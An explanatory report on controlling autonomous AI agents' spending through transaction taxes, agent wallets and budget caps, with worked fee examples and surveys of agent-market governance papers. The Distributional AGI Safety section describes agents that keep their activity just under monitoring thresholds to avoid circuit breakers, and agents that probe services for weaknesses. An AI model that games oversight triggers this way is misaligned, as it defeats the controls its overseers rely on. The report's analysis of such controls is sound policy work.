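# Transaction taxes, agent wallets and budget caps as controls on autonomous AI agents

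## Agents that earn and spend, and three ways to limit them

An autonomous AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal for a person or organisation and chooses the steps itself. Asked about cheap flights to Lisbon, an agent searches the airlines' sites, compares the fares and, if it has the means to pay, buys the ticket, whereas an ordinary chatbot suggests where to look. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economics paper on how agents may affect markets, includes in its description of an agent the ability to send and receive money and to communicate with people and other agents. Here, "owner" means the person or organisation that an agent acts for and whose money it spends.

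Several groups now propose three ways to restrain agents through the money they earn and spend. A transaction tax is a charge on each exchange between agents, either a fixed sum or a share of the amount exchanged. An agent wallet is an account for one agent, separate from the owner's main funds. It normally comes with a spending policy, a set of rules that the wallet software checks before money moves, such as a limit per payment or a list of allowed payees. A hard cap is a spending limit that something outside the agent enforces, so spending stops at the limit whatever the agent decides.

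### How an agent comes to hold money, and who pays for its mistakes

The crudest way to let an agent pay is to give it the password to a bank account. The agent then has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate audit trail, according to the National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026). Payment companies offer narrower access. In the agent wallet built by the payments firm Stripe, the agent requests to spend, the owner gets a notification and approves it, and the wallet issues a single-use card number. Stripe can restrict this credential by amount, currency and merchant, according to its *Giving agents the ability to pay*. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026) reported in October that the owner still had to approve every purchase, and that Stripe listed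 budgets without individual approval as a future feature. Many purchases described as autonomous therefore still need a person's final approval.

One technical reason to put a check between the agent and the money is that a language model samples its output from probabilities, so the same instruction can lead to different actions on different occasions, while a payment system has to apply its rules identically every time. In *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) therefore divide an agent's payment into three layers. In the intent layer, the agent works out what to buy and from whom. The authorization layer tests the proposed payment against fixed rules and either passes it or sends it back. The settlement layer moves the money, with legal finality. Davidovic and Tourpe recommend this design but state explicitly that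 not every existing system follows it.

If money goes missing, the agent's owner is currently the person most likely to bear the loss. The American bank Wells Fargo announced in *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) that it may treat a request that arrives through an outside AI tool as if the customer had made it. Those terms have been in force since 24 November 2026 and, according to the National Law Review's summary, also disclaim any duty to monitor what the agent does. In October, JPMorgan Chase, Charles Schwab and Citigroup said they would not let outside agents move money from inside customers' accounts. JPMorgan also rewrote its agreement so that a customer who gives an agent access despite this authorizes everything it does.

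How far such terms hold up is uncertain. American law limits a consumer's losses from unauthorized electronic transfers, generally to $50 for a lost or stolen card if the customer reports the loss within two business days. But a transfer by someone the customer has given access to counts as authorized until the customer tells the bank that access has ended. The Swedish business site Realtid's *Bankerna* notes that neither regulators nor courts have yet decided whether an AI agent is a "someone" in this sense. Davidovic and Tourpe find the wider law of liability just as unsettled, since it assumes a human intention behind each act. An owner who cannot count on getting money back has good reason to limit what an agent can spend.

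### One agent's day

Suppose a consultant in Rotterdam owns an agent that writes short reports on container freight rates. The agent has its own wallet, whose spending policy allows no payment above $10, and the consultant has set a hard cap of $50 a day on the agent's spending. One morning, a coffee importer's purchasing agent orders a report for $40, payable on delivery. The consultant's agent buys current freight rates from a data company's agent for $8. It pays a second agent $6 to check the figures and draw the charts, and gives that agent another $4 to buy port records from a seller's agent. The $4 is a delegated budget, the part of an agent's budget that it passes to agents working for it. That afternoon, the consultant's agent delivers the report, the importer's agent pays, and the consultant is $22 better off.

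A 5 percent transaction tax would apply each time one agent paid another. It would add 40 cents for the freight rates, 30 cents for the chart work, 20 cents for the port records and $2 for the report, for a total of $2.90. A fixed charge of 25 cents per exchange would total only $1 for the day, but as a share of the price it would be ten times as high for the port records as for the report. Neither version forbids any transaction, so the tax changes what happens only if the agent, or whoever programs it, takes the cost into account, for instance by having the agent draw its own charts instead of hiring help.

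The wallet rule applies just before a payment is sent. If the data company's agent persuades the consultant's agent to buy a premium file for $15, the wallet software refuses the payment because it exceeds the $10 limit. The check does not involve the language model, so the quality of the sales pitch does not affect the result.

The cap limits losses when the agent malfunctions. Suppose that in the evening the agent tries to buy the next morning's rates, the file arrives damaged, and the agent buys it repeatedly. Each purchase costs $8, which is under the limit, and goes to an approved seller, so the wallet rule allows them all. The agent had already spent $18, so four useless purchases bring the total to $50, and the cap blocks the fifth. The consultant has wasted $32 and finishes the day $10 down despite the importer's $40, but the cap prevents further losses. The tax would have added 40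 cents to each useless purchase without stopping any of them, because an agent stuck in a loop doesn't weigh costs.

In Davidovic and Tourpe's terms, the wallet rule and the cap both belong to the authorization layer. A tax would most naturally be deducted at settlement, but it has to affect the agent's choice earlier, in the intent layer, where the agent compares prices. Wallet rules and caps overlap in practice, since wallet software can keep a running daily total as one of its rules. The important difference in the example is that the limit on the total restricted repeated payments, while the limit per payment did not.

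### Protecting the owner and protecting everyone else

All the harm in the Rotterdam case fell on the consultant. Writers on agent payments often group this kind of harm with the damage that many agents may do to people who own none of them. The risk table in Davidovic and Tourpe gives both as grounds for public policy. In the first, an owner gives an agent a broad mandate and the agent makes payments that nobody expected, so the account holder loses money and the payment provider has a dispute to handle. In the second, many agents run on similar models and time or route their payments in the same way, so payment systems run short of ready funds and other users' payments fail. A remedy for one of these problems may do very little for the other.

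Economists call costs of the second sort externalities. This report calls them external harms, meaning costs that a transaction puts on parties who did not agree to it. They can arise even when every agent works as intended. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications. Applying is now so easy that each applicant benefits from sending many applications, and firms report receiving several times as many as in earlier years. Each applicant acts sensibly, but together they clog the labour market, which harms employers and anyone whose careful application is now one of thousands. A spending policy on each applicant's agent would not prevent this, because no agent would be violating it.

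Wallets and caps mainly protect an agent's owner, while taxes mainly protect everyone else. The consultant chose a $50 cap because that was a tolerable loss, and had no reason to consider anyone else's losses. Even if every owner sets a prudent cap, the market may not be safe. If ten thousand owners set the same cap and their agents all react to one piece of news, $500,000 of orders can reach a small market within a minute without any agent exceeding its cap. A regulator could set caps to protect outsiders, but owners set most of the caps now in use. A tax only reduces the consultant's profit, but it protects outsiders by discouraging some of the exchanges that hurt them. It does this most precisely if it is a corrective tax, which is set equal to the external harm.

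Judging a tax requires two more measures, participation and welfare. Participation is how many agents trade and how many exchanges they propose and complete. Welfare is the sum of the participants' payoffs. Both can fall while society as a whole gains. Ignoring the port records, suppose the chart work is worth $6.10 to the consultant's agent and costs the second agent $5.90 to do. At a price of $6, each gains 10 cents. A 30-cent tax exceeds their joint gain of 20 cents, so the hiring does not happen, and participation drops by one exchange and welfare by 20 cents. But if the work would also have flooded a public database with queries and cost its other users $1, losing the exchange leaves society 80 cents better off, even though welfare falls when it includes only the traders' payoffs. Results also depend on whether a study treats the tax revenue as lost or returns it to someone, so a reported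 fall in welfare is hard to interpret without the formula.

### The sandbox economy

The agent economy is the set of markets in which AI agents trade with one another, with or without links to the human economy. The risk to outsiders depends on how close those links are. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual paper by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, calls the agent economy a "sandbox economy", after the closed areas in which programmers run untested software.

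They describe such economies by origin and permeability. An economy may be planned for a purpose, such as safe experiment, or it may grow spontaneously as people adopt agents. Permeability is the extent to which events inside the economy can affect the outside, and vice versa. A laboratory market with play money is planned and sealed, while a supervised trial in which agents deal with real customers is planned and permeable. If an economy is both spontaneous and fully permeable, its agents are taking part in the existing human economy. The consultant's agent does this, since it earns ordinary dollars. An economy can also become partly sealed without anyone planning it, if people and agents find it awkward to do business with each other.

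Tomašev and colleagues expect a spontaneous and permeable agent economy unless something changes. Agents are spreading fast, and common technical standards already let agents from different makers communicate and use the same tools, so markets among them can form without anyone designing them. A fully sealed economy would be useless to the people the agents serve, who want real hotel rooms and goods, so there will always be some contact with the human economy. How permeable the agent economy is depends on many separate choices about what agents may buy, from whom and in what currency, and no single actor controls them all. An owner who kept an agent out of ordinary commerce would give up the benefit and barely reduce the overall danger. Sealing the economy off therefore requires many parties to act together, which is hard to arrange.

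The paper argues that a crash among agents could spread into the human economy if the boundary between the two were permeable enough. Its precedent is the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse of share prices usually attributed to automated trading. The proposed remedies include separate currencies for agents and equal starting budgets. The forecast is a premise that the paper supports with reasons, but not with a model or measurement of how permeable the agent economy will become.

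Events since then fit it only partly. Within a single week, three large banks shut outside agents out of customers' accounts. Amazon also put technical blocks in the way of Meta's assistant Muse. These moves made the boundary harder to cross, though nobody had planned their combined effect. The banks were partly protecting their own interests. Besides fraud, the National Law Review cites the fear that agents would move household savings into accounts paying better interest. But Muse can still pay shops through Stripe's wallet. One firm can block agents from its own services and still leave the economy permeable, roughly as the collective-action argument implies.

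Traffic across that boundary is growing quickly from a very low base. Stripe's chief economist said daily spending through the company's agent wallet in mid-November 2026 was almost 80 times its level in early September, Inc. Russia (2026) reported, though Stripe has not disclosed the sums. Uber counted four rides and about 500 meal deliveries booked by agents in the busy week around Halloween, out of some 320 million rides and orders, or fewer than two in a million, according to the German trade site etailment's *Uber Eats* (2026). Both companies' figures cover agents that buy from ordinary businesses on a person's behalf and exclude trade between agents, which a transaction tax would target.

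## What a fee on agents is meant to do, and when a cap does better

The idea of a corrective tax goes back to a 1920 book by the English economist Arthur Pigou. A factory owner weighs the coal bill against the price of the goods but ignores the soot on the neighbours' washing, so the factory emits too much smoke. A tax equal to the damage makes the owner take the soot into account, and nobody has to decide how many hours a day the factory may run. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) apply this reasoning to AI companies, and much of it also applies to individual agents.

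### A fee on price enquiries

Suppose an agent looks for the cheapest supplier of a spare part by sending price enquiries to a quotation service that many other agents also use. Sending n enquiries gains the agent's owner 10n − 0.05n² cents. Early enquiries often find a better offer and later ones seldom do, so the value of one more enquiry, 10 − 0.1n cents, falls steadily and reaches zero at the hundredth. Each enquiry also slows the service, which costs its other users 4 cents.

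Without a fee, the agent sends 100 enquiries, because each one is worth something to the agent's owner. With a corrective tax of 4 cents per enquiry, it stops at 60, where one more enquiry would be worth exactly 4 cents. The table gives the outcome for several fees, with all sums in cents.

| Fee per enquiry | Enquiries sent | Owner's gain before the fee | Harm to others | Net gain to all | Fees collected |
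|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 480 | 320 | 160 | 160 |
| 4 | 60 | 420 | 240 | 180 | 240 |
| 6 | 40 | 320 | 160 | 160 | 240 |
| 8 | 20 | 180 | 80 | 100 | 160 |

The 40 enquiries that disappear under the 4-cent fee were worth 80 cents to the owner and cost the other users 160 cents, so the group gains 80 cents overall. The owner's own gain falls from 500 cents to 180. The overall figure counts the 240 cents in fees as a transfer, not a loss. If the other users receive that money, it exactly covers their remaining harm. A study that counted the fees as a loss would report a total of minus 60 cents and conclude that the fee had failed.

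If the enquiries had harmed nobody, the fee would have destroyed 80 cents of gains for no benefit. Economists call this a deadweight loss, which is the value of the exchanges a tax prevents, as distinct from the money it raises. Here it is half the fee times the number of enquiries lost, or ½ × 4 × 40. Doubling the fee to 8 cents removes 80 enquiries and quadruples the loss to 320 cents. The loss is also larger when the agent responds more strongly to the fee. Software that checks the fee against the value of every message may respond more strongly than a person would, which would make a well-set fee more effective but cause a badly set one to destroy more value.

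Setting the fee requires an estimate of the harm to outsiders. Faivre and Cen count this among the weaknesses of corrective taxes, since that harm is often unknown and varies with circumstances. In the example, a fee that is 2 cents too high or too low still gains 60 of the possible 80 cents, and any fee below 8 cents is better than none. A fee above 8 cents does more damage than the enquiries did. A regulator who is unsure of the harm therefore has some reason to start low, because too small a fee wastes part of the benefit but cannot leave people worse off than no fee. A government that mainly wanted revenue would charge 5 cents, which raises the most money whatever the harm.

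All of this assumes that the agent reacts to the fee. If the programmer had told it to send 100 enquiries regardless, the owner would pay 400 cents and the service would be as slow as before. Faivre and Cen distinguish three reactions to a corrective tax: a firm does less of the taxed activity, switches to something less harmful, or passes the cost on to its customers. Passing the cost on can still reduce the activity, because customers buy less at a higher price. But the burden can then fall on people the legislator did not mean to tax, and a firm that still profits from the activity after tax can treat the tax as an ordinary fee and continue. For some harms, such as discrimination or the loss of privacy, they doubt that a price is appropriate, because it implies that some violation is acceptable as long as the violator pays.

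### One fee for unequal harms

Now suppose the agent uses two quotation services, with the same gain curve for each. An enquiry costs other users 8 cents at one service, which is overloaded, and nothing at the other, which has idle capacity. The average harm is still 4 cents, so a regulator who cannot tell the two services apart sets a 4-cent fee for both.

The agent sends 60 enquiries to each service. At the overloaded service, these yield 420 cents and do 480 cents of harm, a net loss of 60. At the idle service, they yield 420 cents and do no harm, but 100 enquiries would have yielded 500. The net total is 360 cents. It would have been 200 with no fee, and 520 with a fee of 8 cents at the overloaded service and none at the idle one. The flat fee achieves only half of the possible improvement because it discourages harmless enquiries too much and harmful ones too little.

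A fee that roughly equals the average harm can still be worse than no fee if the harmful activity doesn't respond to it. Suppose the agent needs exactly 50 quotations from the overloaded service and would pay half a dollar for each. A 4-cent fee doesn't stop any of them, but at the idle service it still removes 40 harmless enquiries worth 80 cents in total.

Faivre and Cen note that a uniform tax per gallon on water for cooling data centres is the same in a dry region as where water is plentiful, even though a gallon drawn in the dry region does more harm. They accept a uniform rate as a second-best approximation when nobody can measure the differences. For agents the differences could be large. One price enquiry may cost a big retailer almost nothing but overwhelm a small shop's website, and a sale between two agents may be harmless or part of a fraud. A rate that varies with the harm solves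 the problem in principle, but someone has to measure the harm of each message or payment, and at a fraction of a cent per message the measuring can easily cost more than it saves.

### What to charge the fee on

A fee on each interaction comes closest to the enquiry example, and a working version already exists. Shahidi and colleagues describe "pay-per-crawl", a feature from Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, that lets site owners charge automated visitors for access. They say it reflects Pigou's intuition that market participants should pay for the costs they impose on others. The fee goes to the site, which bears the cost, so no government has to estimate that cost. But the site owner has a reason to charge more than the cost. If the quotation service bore the 4-cent cost of each enquiry itself and could set its own price, it would earn most by charging 7 cents. The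 agent would then send 30 enquiries, for a net gain of 135 cents, compared with 100 cents without a fee and a maximum of 180.

Shahidi and colleagues also expect social media platforms to charge for each post, mainly to identify serious senders rather than to cover server costs. The effort of writing a post or a job application used to show that the sender was serious. Agents remove that effort, so the message no longer shows this. A charge restores some of the signal, because a sender who expects little from a message will not pay to send it. The right charge depends on how well it separates serious senders from the rest, and could be far from the cost of handling the message. A charge works less well where some senders are much richer than others.

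A tax on the amount paid would miss the enquiries, because asking for a price is free. Such a tax suits harm that grows with the sums involved, for instance if large trades unsettle a market more than small ones. It is easy to collect where payments pass through a few companies. Its defect as a corrective tax is that expensive purchases are not usually more harmful than cheap ones.

Suppose instead that the government takes a fifth of what the agent earns. The owner keeps 80 percent of 10n − 0.05n², which is still largest at 100 enquiries. The tax raises 100 cents, causes no deadweight loss in this example, and leaves the harm at 400. Economists value taxes on pure profit because they don't change choices like this one, but that also makes them useless for correcting harm. In practice, owners may respond by moving their agents to another country or deciding that running one is not worth the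 trouble.

Computation is the remaining candidate, and Faivre and Cen compare several ways of measuring it. A charge on tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write and by which providers usually bill, covers the use of models but not their training. A charge on rented machine time covers training as well, but a large firm can avoid it by building its own data centre. A tax on the data centre's electricity and water covers all of these cases and uses existing meters, but the meters don't distinguish AI from other computing. Any of these charges is reasonably well suited to harms that come from power demand. They are poor substitutes for a charge on the enquiries themselves, because sending a stock message takes very little computation and comparing the answers carefully takes a lot. An agent taxed on computation might well send more messages and compare the answers less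 carefully.

Faivre and Cen's general rule is that a tax corrects harm better the more directly it targets the harmful act. In their account, the reason to tax profit and revenue is redistribution or paying for oversight. None of the four charges is good at both correcting harm and raising money for those purposes.

### How a tax builds up along a chain

When agents hire other agents, a turnover tax compounds, because it applies to the full value of every payment with no allowance for tax paid earlier. Suppose the tax is 5 percent, a customer pays $100 for a job, and each agent passes everything it receives to the next. Then $95 arrives after one payment, $90.25 after two, $85.74 after three and $81.45 after four, by which point the tax has taken 18.5 percent. After ten payments it would have taken 40 percent.

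Real chains lose less, because each agent keeps part of its payment for its own work. The Rotterdam consultant's agent sold a $40 freight report and bought in data and charts for it. A 5 percent tax on each payment came to $2.90, or 7.25 percent of the final price. If the agent had done all the work itself, the tax would have been $2. The extra 90 cents is a penalty for using specialists, even if they are better and cheaper, and it gives owners a reason to merge several agents into one.

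Most countries deal with this through a value added tax, under which each seller deducts the tax already paid on its purchases. The consultant's agent would owe 5 percent of the $22 it added, the data seller 5 percent of $8, and so on down the chain. The total would be $2 however many agents took part. This is the better design for a tax meant to raise money.

Buyers further up the chain should not be able to deduct a corrective tax. If the agent that drew the charts, in the middle of the chain, flooded a public database with queries, a deduction would refund the charge meant to discourage that harm. If each of four steps harms outsiders, the final buyer should face four charges. This build-up is a fault only where the tax exceeds the harm at some step, as it usually will with a flat percentage on every payment.

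### Fees inside a designed agent market

The most specific proposals for charging agents come from the Google DeepMind group that described the sandbox economy. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence, meaning a system able to do any task that people routinely do, may first appear in a network of specialised agents that delegate work to one another. No single developer could test such a system before release, so the group proposes four layers of safeguards in the market where the agents meet: market design, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Fees are part of market design. The group would charge directly for actions that use disproportionate computing resources, pollute shared information or add to systemic risk.

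As an example, Tomašev and colleagues propose a fee for writing to a shared database that agents search for relevant passages before they answer a question. An agent that fills the database with near-copies of existing entries makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate. Software would calculate the fee at the time of writing, based on how closely the new text resembles verified entries in meaning. Text that is 95 percent redundant would incur a high fee, and new, verifiable information a low one. Unlike a flat fee, this one is meant to rise with the harm.

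Resemblance may not be a good measure of harm. When a second laboratory confirms a finding, its entry is very similar to the first laboratory's, and may be more valuable for that reason. The paper acknowledges that some redundancy may be desirable. It also calls the scheme highly contextual and says that wider use would need estimators of the value of information for each kind of problem. Those estimators would be the hardest part of the scheme to build, and nobody has supplied one.

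One proposal for deterring spam is a micro-tax on interactions between agents. When another message costs almost nothing, agents can wear a counterparty down with repeated offers, poll a service many times a second, or probe it for weaknesses. The proposal is modeled on the Tobin tax, a small tax on currency exchange that the American economist James Tobin suggested in the 1970s to discourage short-term speculation. The more often traders trade, the more tax they pay. At 0.1 percent on each exchange, an investor who buys a currency and sells it a year later pays about 0.2 percent. A speculator who does the same on each of 250 trading days pays about 50 percent of the money traded with over the year, and nearly always has to stop.

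The theory behind the Tobin tax assumes that frequent traders do the damage, but some of them help the market. A dealer who always stands ready to buy and sell also trades constantly for small margins, and other people rely on that dealer to trade at a fair price. A later section covers evidence from stock markets on which effect is larger. Frequent activity by agents is similarly ambiguous, since rapid polling may be an attack or may be how a diligent agent keeps its prices current. Tomašev and colleagues say that micro-taxes are "not without risks or downsides" but do not list them.

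The third idea is a fee that rises under stress. It is part of a set of circuit breakers, which are automatic controls triggered by warning signs such as a sudden jump in transactions between agents or one group's accumulation of resources. The mildest controls raise transaction costs or limit request rates for particular fast-moving agents or parts of the market, and the most severe one pauses all non-essential activity. Raising the fee under stress makes good sense in Pigou's terms, because an extra transaction does more harm in a crowded market than in a quiet one.

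But agents that can foresee the surcharge have a reason to trade before it arrives, which might cause the rush it was meant to prevent. In their discussion of monitoring, Tomašev and colleagues expect capable agents to keep their activity just under any fixed threshold, and they recommend changing triggers that participants cannot see. Hiding the trigger makes evasion harder, but an agent cannot weigh a cost it doesn't know about, so the surcharge then works less like a price and more like a fine or a barrier.

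The paper proposes no rate for any of these fees and reports no trial or simulation of them. It presents the measures as open research problems and calls for prototypes in narrow, controllable settings.

### The token tax

In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a token tax to raise revenue. Any reduction in harmful behaviour by agents would be a side effect. Governments depend heavily on taxing wages, and if AI takes over much of people's work, this income will shrink just as more people need support. The tax would be a percentage added to what a provider bills for the use of a model, so at 10 percent, a dollar's worth of tokens would cost an extra 10 cents. It would be due in the user's country, so countries without AI companies of their own would also receive revenue.

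Collecting it is difficult because only the provider knows for certain how many tokens a model has produced. The same text can break into different numbers of tokens, some models generate long hidden reasoning that no customer sees, and a provider can secretly run a cheaper model than the one it bills for. Irwin and colleagues therefore give the auditing to the companies whose computers run the models, and divide it into three stages:

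1. The computing company checks the provider's reported token count against its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, the provider pays a standard amount based on average use for that type of model and language. The precedent is Norway's "norm" tax, which relies on a reference value where a company's own figures can't be trusted.
3. As a last resort, auditors get access to the model's inner workings and count for themselves.

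According to the paper, the techniques for the first two stages are still unsolved problems. A government that introduced the tax now would therefore have to go straight to inspecting the models, which companies resist because it exposes trade secrets. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's comparison of taxes, where the token tax scores "high" for auditability.

The tax would apply only to final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another would be exempt. This prevents the build-up described above. It would also leave the whole Rotterdam chain untaxed, from the port records to the coffee importer, because everyone in it is a business. The exemption conflicts somewhat with the aim of replacing lost taxes on wages. Firms that replace staff with software use AI to produce something else, and if that use is exempt, the tax reaches them only where consumers buy AI services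 directly.

Irwin and colleagues cite research that supports the objection that the tax would slow innovation. It shows that inventive firms and people move to places with lower taxes. They reply that a threshold could spare smaller companies, that the tax could be phased in once AI profits become very large, and that a tax on consumption leaves the incentive to invest intact. These replies are reasonable for a tax meant to raise money in the future, but a tax that waits for enormous profits does nothing about agents that crowd a service today. Irwin and colleagues respond similarly to people who say that cheap AI will spread its benefits widely if left alone, proposing to wait for the transformation and then tax it.

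Companies that download an open model and run it on their own machines are harder to tax, because no provider bills them and no outside computing company keeps a record. Irwin and colleagues treat this as a core weakness and suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and into hardware that can attest to what it has been running. Until that research produces something usable, the tax would push the largest users towards running their own models.

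A tax on raw computation, measured in the elementary arithmetic operations that chips perform, would be easier to audit than a token tax, as the paper acknowledges. But the paper argues that computation is a poor measure of economic value. Suppose a provider improves a model so that it writes the same 1,000 tokens of website code with half the operations. The code displaces as much human work as before, and the token tax stays the same, but the computation tax halves. This is a good argument for taxing tokens if the tax is meant to replace lost income from wages. If it is meant to correct harm, taxing computation can be better. When the harm is strain on the electricity grid, for example, half the operations do roughly half the harm, so the tax should fall. The paper would also support combining the two taxes.

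Both versions have a drawback for safety. Tomašev and colleagues worry that an agent that rigorously checks its own actions already loses business to careless competitors, because checking takes computation and time. A tax on tokens or operations would add to that disadvantage. The researchers suggest safety certificates that buyers would pay a premium for. Certified agents could also be exempt from the tax, but the exemption would be one more thing to verify.

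No one knows how much any of this would cost the economy. Irwin and colleagues say that before anyone adopts the tax, economists should model its deadweight loss and the share of the tax that companies would pass on to customers. They don't estimate either.

### Why not simply tax the robots

An older idea is to tax the machine itself, either with a fixed levy on each robot or by taxing software as if it earned a salary. Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, reject both because a machine has no legal standing or country of tax residence, so a person or company has to be liable. They also object that a levy per machine is the same whether the machine replaces a worker or makes one safer and better paid. Software agents also can't be counted the way robots can, because one program can run as a single agent or as fifty. The paper's argument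 about robots only touches on this difficulty.

They would instead tax the owner on the share of a firm's value added that its machines produce. In their example, a delivery company replaces 70 of its 100 workers with software agents and delivery robots and adds $1,000,000 of value in a month. An attribution procedure credits 25 percent of that value to the software and 30 percent to the robots. After $50,000 of allowed costs, the taxable amount is $500,000. The rate starts at 12 percent, rises by 5.6 points because the company displaced so many people, and falls by 3 points for retraining and 2 for fewer traffic accidents. At the resulting rate of 12.6 percent, the company owes $63,000. Of this, 40 percent goes to cut payroll taxes and the rest goes to a public investment fund.

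The bill depends on how much of the value is attributed to the machines, and the percentages in the example are assumptions. If the machines' share had been 45 percent, the bill would have been $50,400, a fifth less. Syed and colleagues suggest estimating each factor's share by removing it and seeing how much value is lost, or by using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages each participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could join. If a dispatcher and a program can route vans only together, removing either one eliminates all the value, so the removal test credits each with the whole, while the Shapley value credits each with half. The equal split is a fair convention, but a tax authority would struggle to defend it in court as a measurement.

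The paper acknowledges this imprecision where human and machine work are closely intertwined. It also predicts that firms will relabel replacement as assistance, or split automated tasks into small pieces to qualify for credits. It reports favourable tendencies in a simulated economy but gives no numerical results, so the case for the levy rests on its design.

### Prices or quantities

A regulator who knew everything could achieve the same result with a 4-cent fee or a limit of 60 enquiries. The two differ only when the regulator is unsure. In the standard analysis of that situation, *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared the damage each does when the regulator must set it in advance and the regulated party later learns its true costs.

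Suppose the regulator's estimate of the agent's gain is off by 2 cents either way. An extra enquiry is worth 12 − 0.1n cents on half of all days (good days) and 8 − 0.1n cents on the other half (bad days). The harm stays at 4 cents. Under the fee, the agent sends 80 enquiries on good days and 40 on bad days, for net gains of 320 and 80 cents, an average of 200. Under a cap of 60, it sends 60 every day, for net gains of 300 and 60 cents, an average of 180. The cap yields 20 cents less on average because it stops useful enquiries on good days and permits wasteful ones on bad days. The fee avoids both problems because the agent knows which kind of day it is, though the regulator doesn't, and can adjust how many enquiries it sends.

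Weitzman derived a general expression for this difference. He wrote about producing something desirable, such as clean air, so the quantity here is the number of enquiries that the agent refrains from sending. Restraint has a cost C, the gain forgone, and a benefit B, the harm avoided. The advantage of a price over a quantity is then approximately

Δ = σ² (B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, C″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of restraint rises, and B″, which is zero or negative, is the rate at which its marginal benefit changes. In the example σ² is 4, C″ is 0.1 and B″ is 0, which gives the 20 cents. The sign depends only on the sum of B″ and C″. Quantities are better if and only if the benefits curve more than the costs.

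For agents this means comparing two slopes. If each enquiry around the sixtieth did 0.2 cents more harm than the one before it, B″ would be −0.2 and the cap would do better than the fee by 20 cents. At 0.1 cents the two would do equally well. Uncertainty about the size of the harm doesn't appear in the formula because it makes both instruments worse by the same amount. A larger error about the agent's gain widens any advantage one instrument has over the other, but doesn't change which one is better.

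The extreme case is a service that collapses above 60 enquiries. The 4-cent fee now causes a collapse on every good day. The fee had been 20 cents ahead of the cap on average, so the cap becomes the better choice if a collapse costs the other users more than 40 cents, and a real outage would cost far more. Raising the fee to 6 cents would hold the agent to 60 enquiries on good days and 20 on bad ones, and would match the cap at 180 cents. But this works only if the error in the expected value of an enquiry never exceeds 2 cents. On a day when an enquiry is worth 3 cents more than expected, the agent sends 70 and the service goes down, while the cap would keep it running. Weitzman makes the same point with a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply them is inefficient, since some could do it more cheaply than others, but it is much better than naming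 a price and hoping that enough planes turn up.

He also noticed that prices have a very large advantage only in a narrow set of conditions, but can go badly wrong if the benefit curve bends sharply or if marginal cost is nearly flat, because a small error in the price then produces a huge error in the quantity. If the value of an enquiry fell by 0.01 cents with each one sent instead of 0.1, a 2-cent surprise would change the number sent by 200 instead of 20. Agents that can repeat an action endlessly at almost no cost may often respond this strongly to small price errors, and a planner who is unsure how steep the benefit and cost curves are has a reason to prefer the cap.

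The formula assumes that the agent's gain and the harm vary independently, but a footnote in the paper covers the case in which they rise and fall together. Suppose an enquiry does 6 cents of harm on good days and 2 cents on bad ones, as might happen if everyone's agent rushes to the same ticket sale. The average gain under the 4-cent fee drops to 160 cents, because the agent sends the most enquiries when the service is busiest. The cap still yields 180 cents. A fee that rose to 6 cents on good days and fell to 2 cents on bad ones would do as well as the cap, because it would hold the agent to 60 enquiries every day. If a fee is used, this supports the stress surcharge that Tomašev and colleagues propose, provided it reacts in time.

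Having many agents strengthens the case for a fee over caps, provided their good days don't all coincide. Suppose two agents share the service and one has a good day whenever the other has a bad one. A 4-cent fee leads them to send 80 and 40 enquiries, the same total of 120 as under two caps of 60, but more of the enquiries come from the agent that gains more from them, and the pair is 40 cents better off. Weitzman shows that this advantage grows with the number of producers if their costs are independent, and vanishes if their costs are perfectly correlated, because the group then behaves like one large producer. Agents built on the same few models and reacting to the same news could come close to perfect correlation. In the example, both agents would then send 80 enquiries on the same day, a total of 160 for a service with room for 120.

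Tradable allowances could combine a fixed total with this flexibility. Each agent would receive the right to send 60 enquiries and could sell what it did not need. However, *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's comparison to such schemes and finds that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. If the benefits of restraint are independent across goods, tradable limits are never the best of the three instruments. This applies to enquiries to two unrelated services, because a trade could move most of the traffic to one of them, and its users would not benefit from the reduced traffic at the other.

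Weitzman assumes that the producer maximises profit, but some agents won't. An agent that ignores prices and always sends 100 enquiries produces a net gain of 100 cents with or without a 4-cent fee, and 180 cents under a cap of 60. Such indifference to prices may be part of why organisations rarely use them to control their own parts. Weitzman found it startling that private firms almost never do so, and mentions that Ford and General Motors tried internal prices and went back to ordinary planning. An owner's relation to an agent is more like a firm's to a department than a government's to an industry, and owners do set budgets.

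The cap in these examples limits the number of enquiries, however, while a budget in dollars limits only spending. If enquiries are free, an agent with a budget of one cent can still send a million of them. Charging a fee makes the budget limit enquiries too. If each enquiry costs 4 cents and the agent can spend at most $2.40 on these fees, it can never send more than 60, and on bad days it stops at 40 because the rest aren't worth the fee. The service never collapses, and the average net gain is 190 cents, compared with 180 for the cap alone.

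## A simulated agent market under a transaction tax

*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) reports one of the few published tests of a transaction tax on AI agents. It introduces a simulated market called SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems) and runs it under various tax rates, charges for external harm, audits and automatic freezes. A fee changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent takes it into account, but the main experiments use scripted agents, which follow fixed rules even when a tax or other control makes those rules expensive to follow. The results therefore mainly show what a tax takes out of a market when the agents don't respond to it.

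### How SWARM scores an interaction

At each step, one agent proposes an interaction to another, which accepts or rejects it. Nobody can see directly whether the interaction is beneficial or harmful, so SWARM scores the visible signs of quality on a scale from −1 to +1:

v̂ = 0.4 × task progress + 0.2 × rework + 0.2 × verification + 0.2 × engagement

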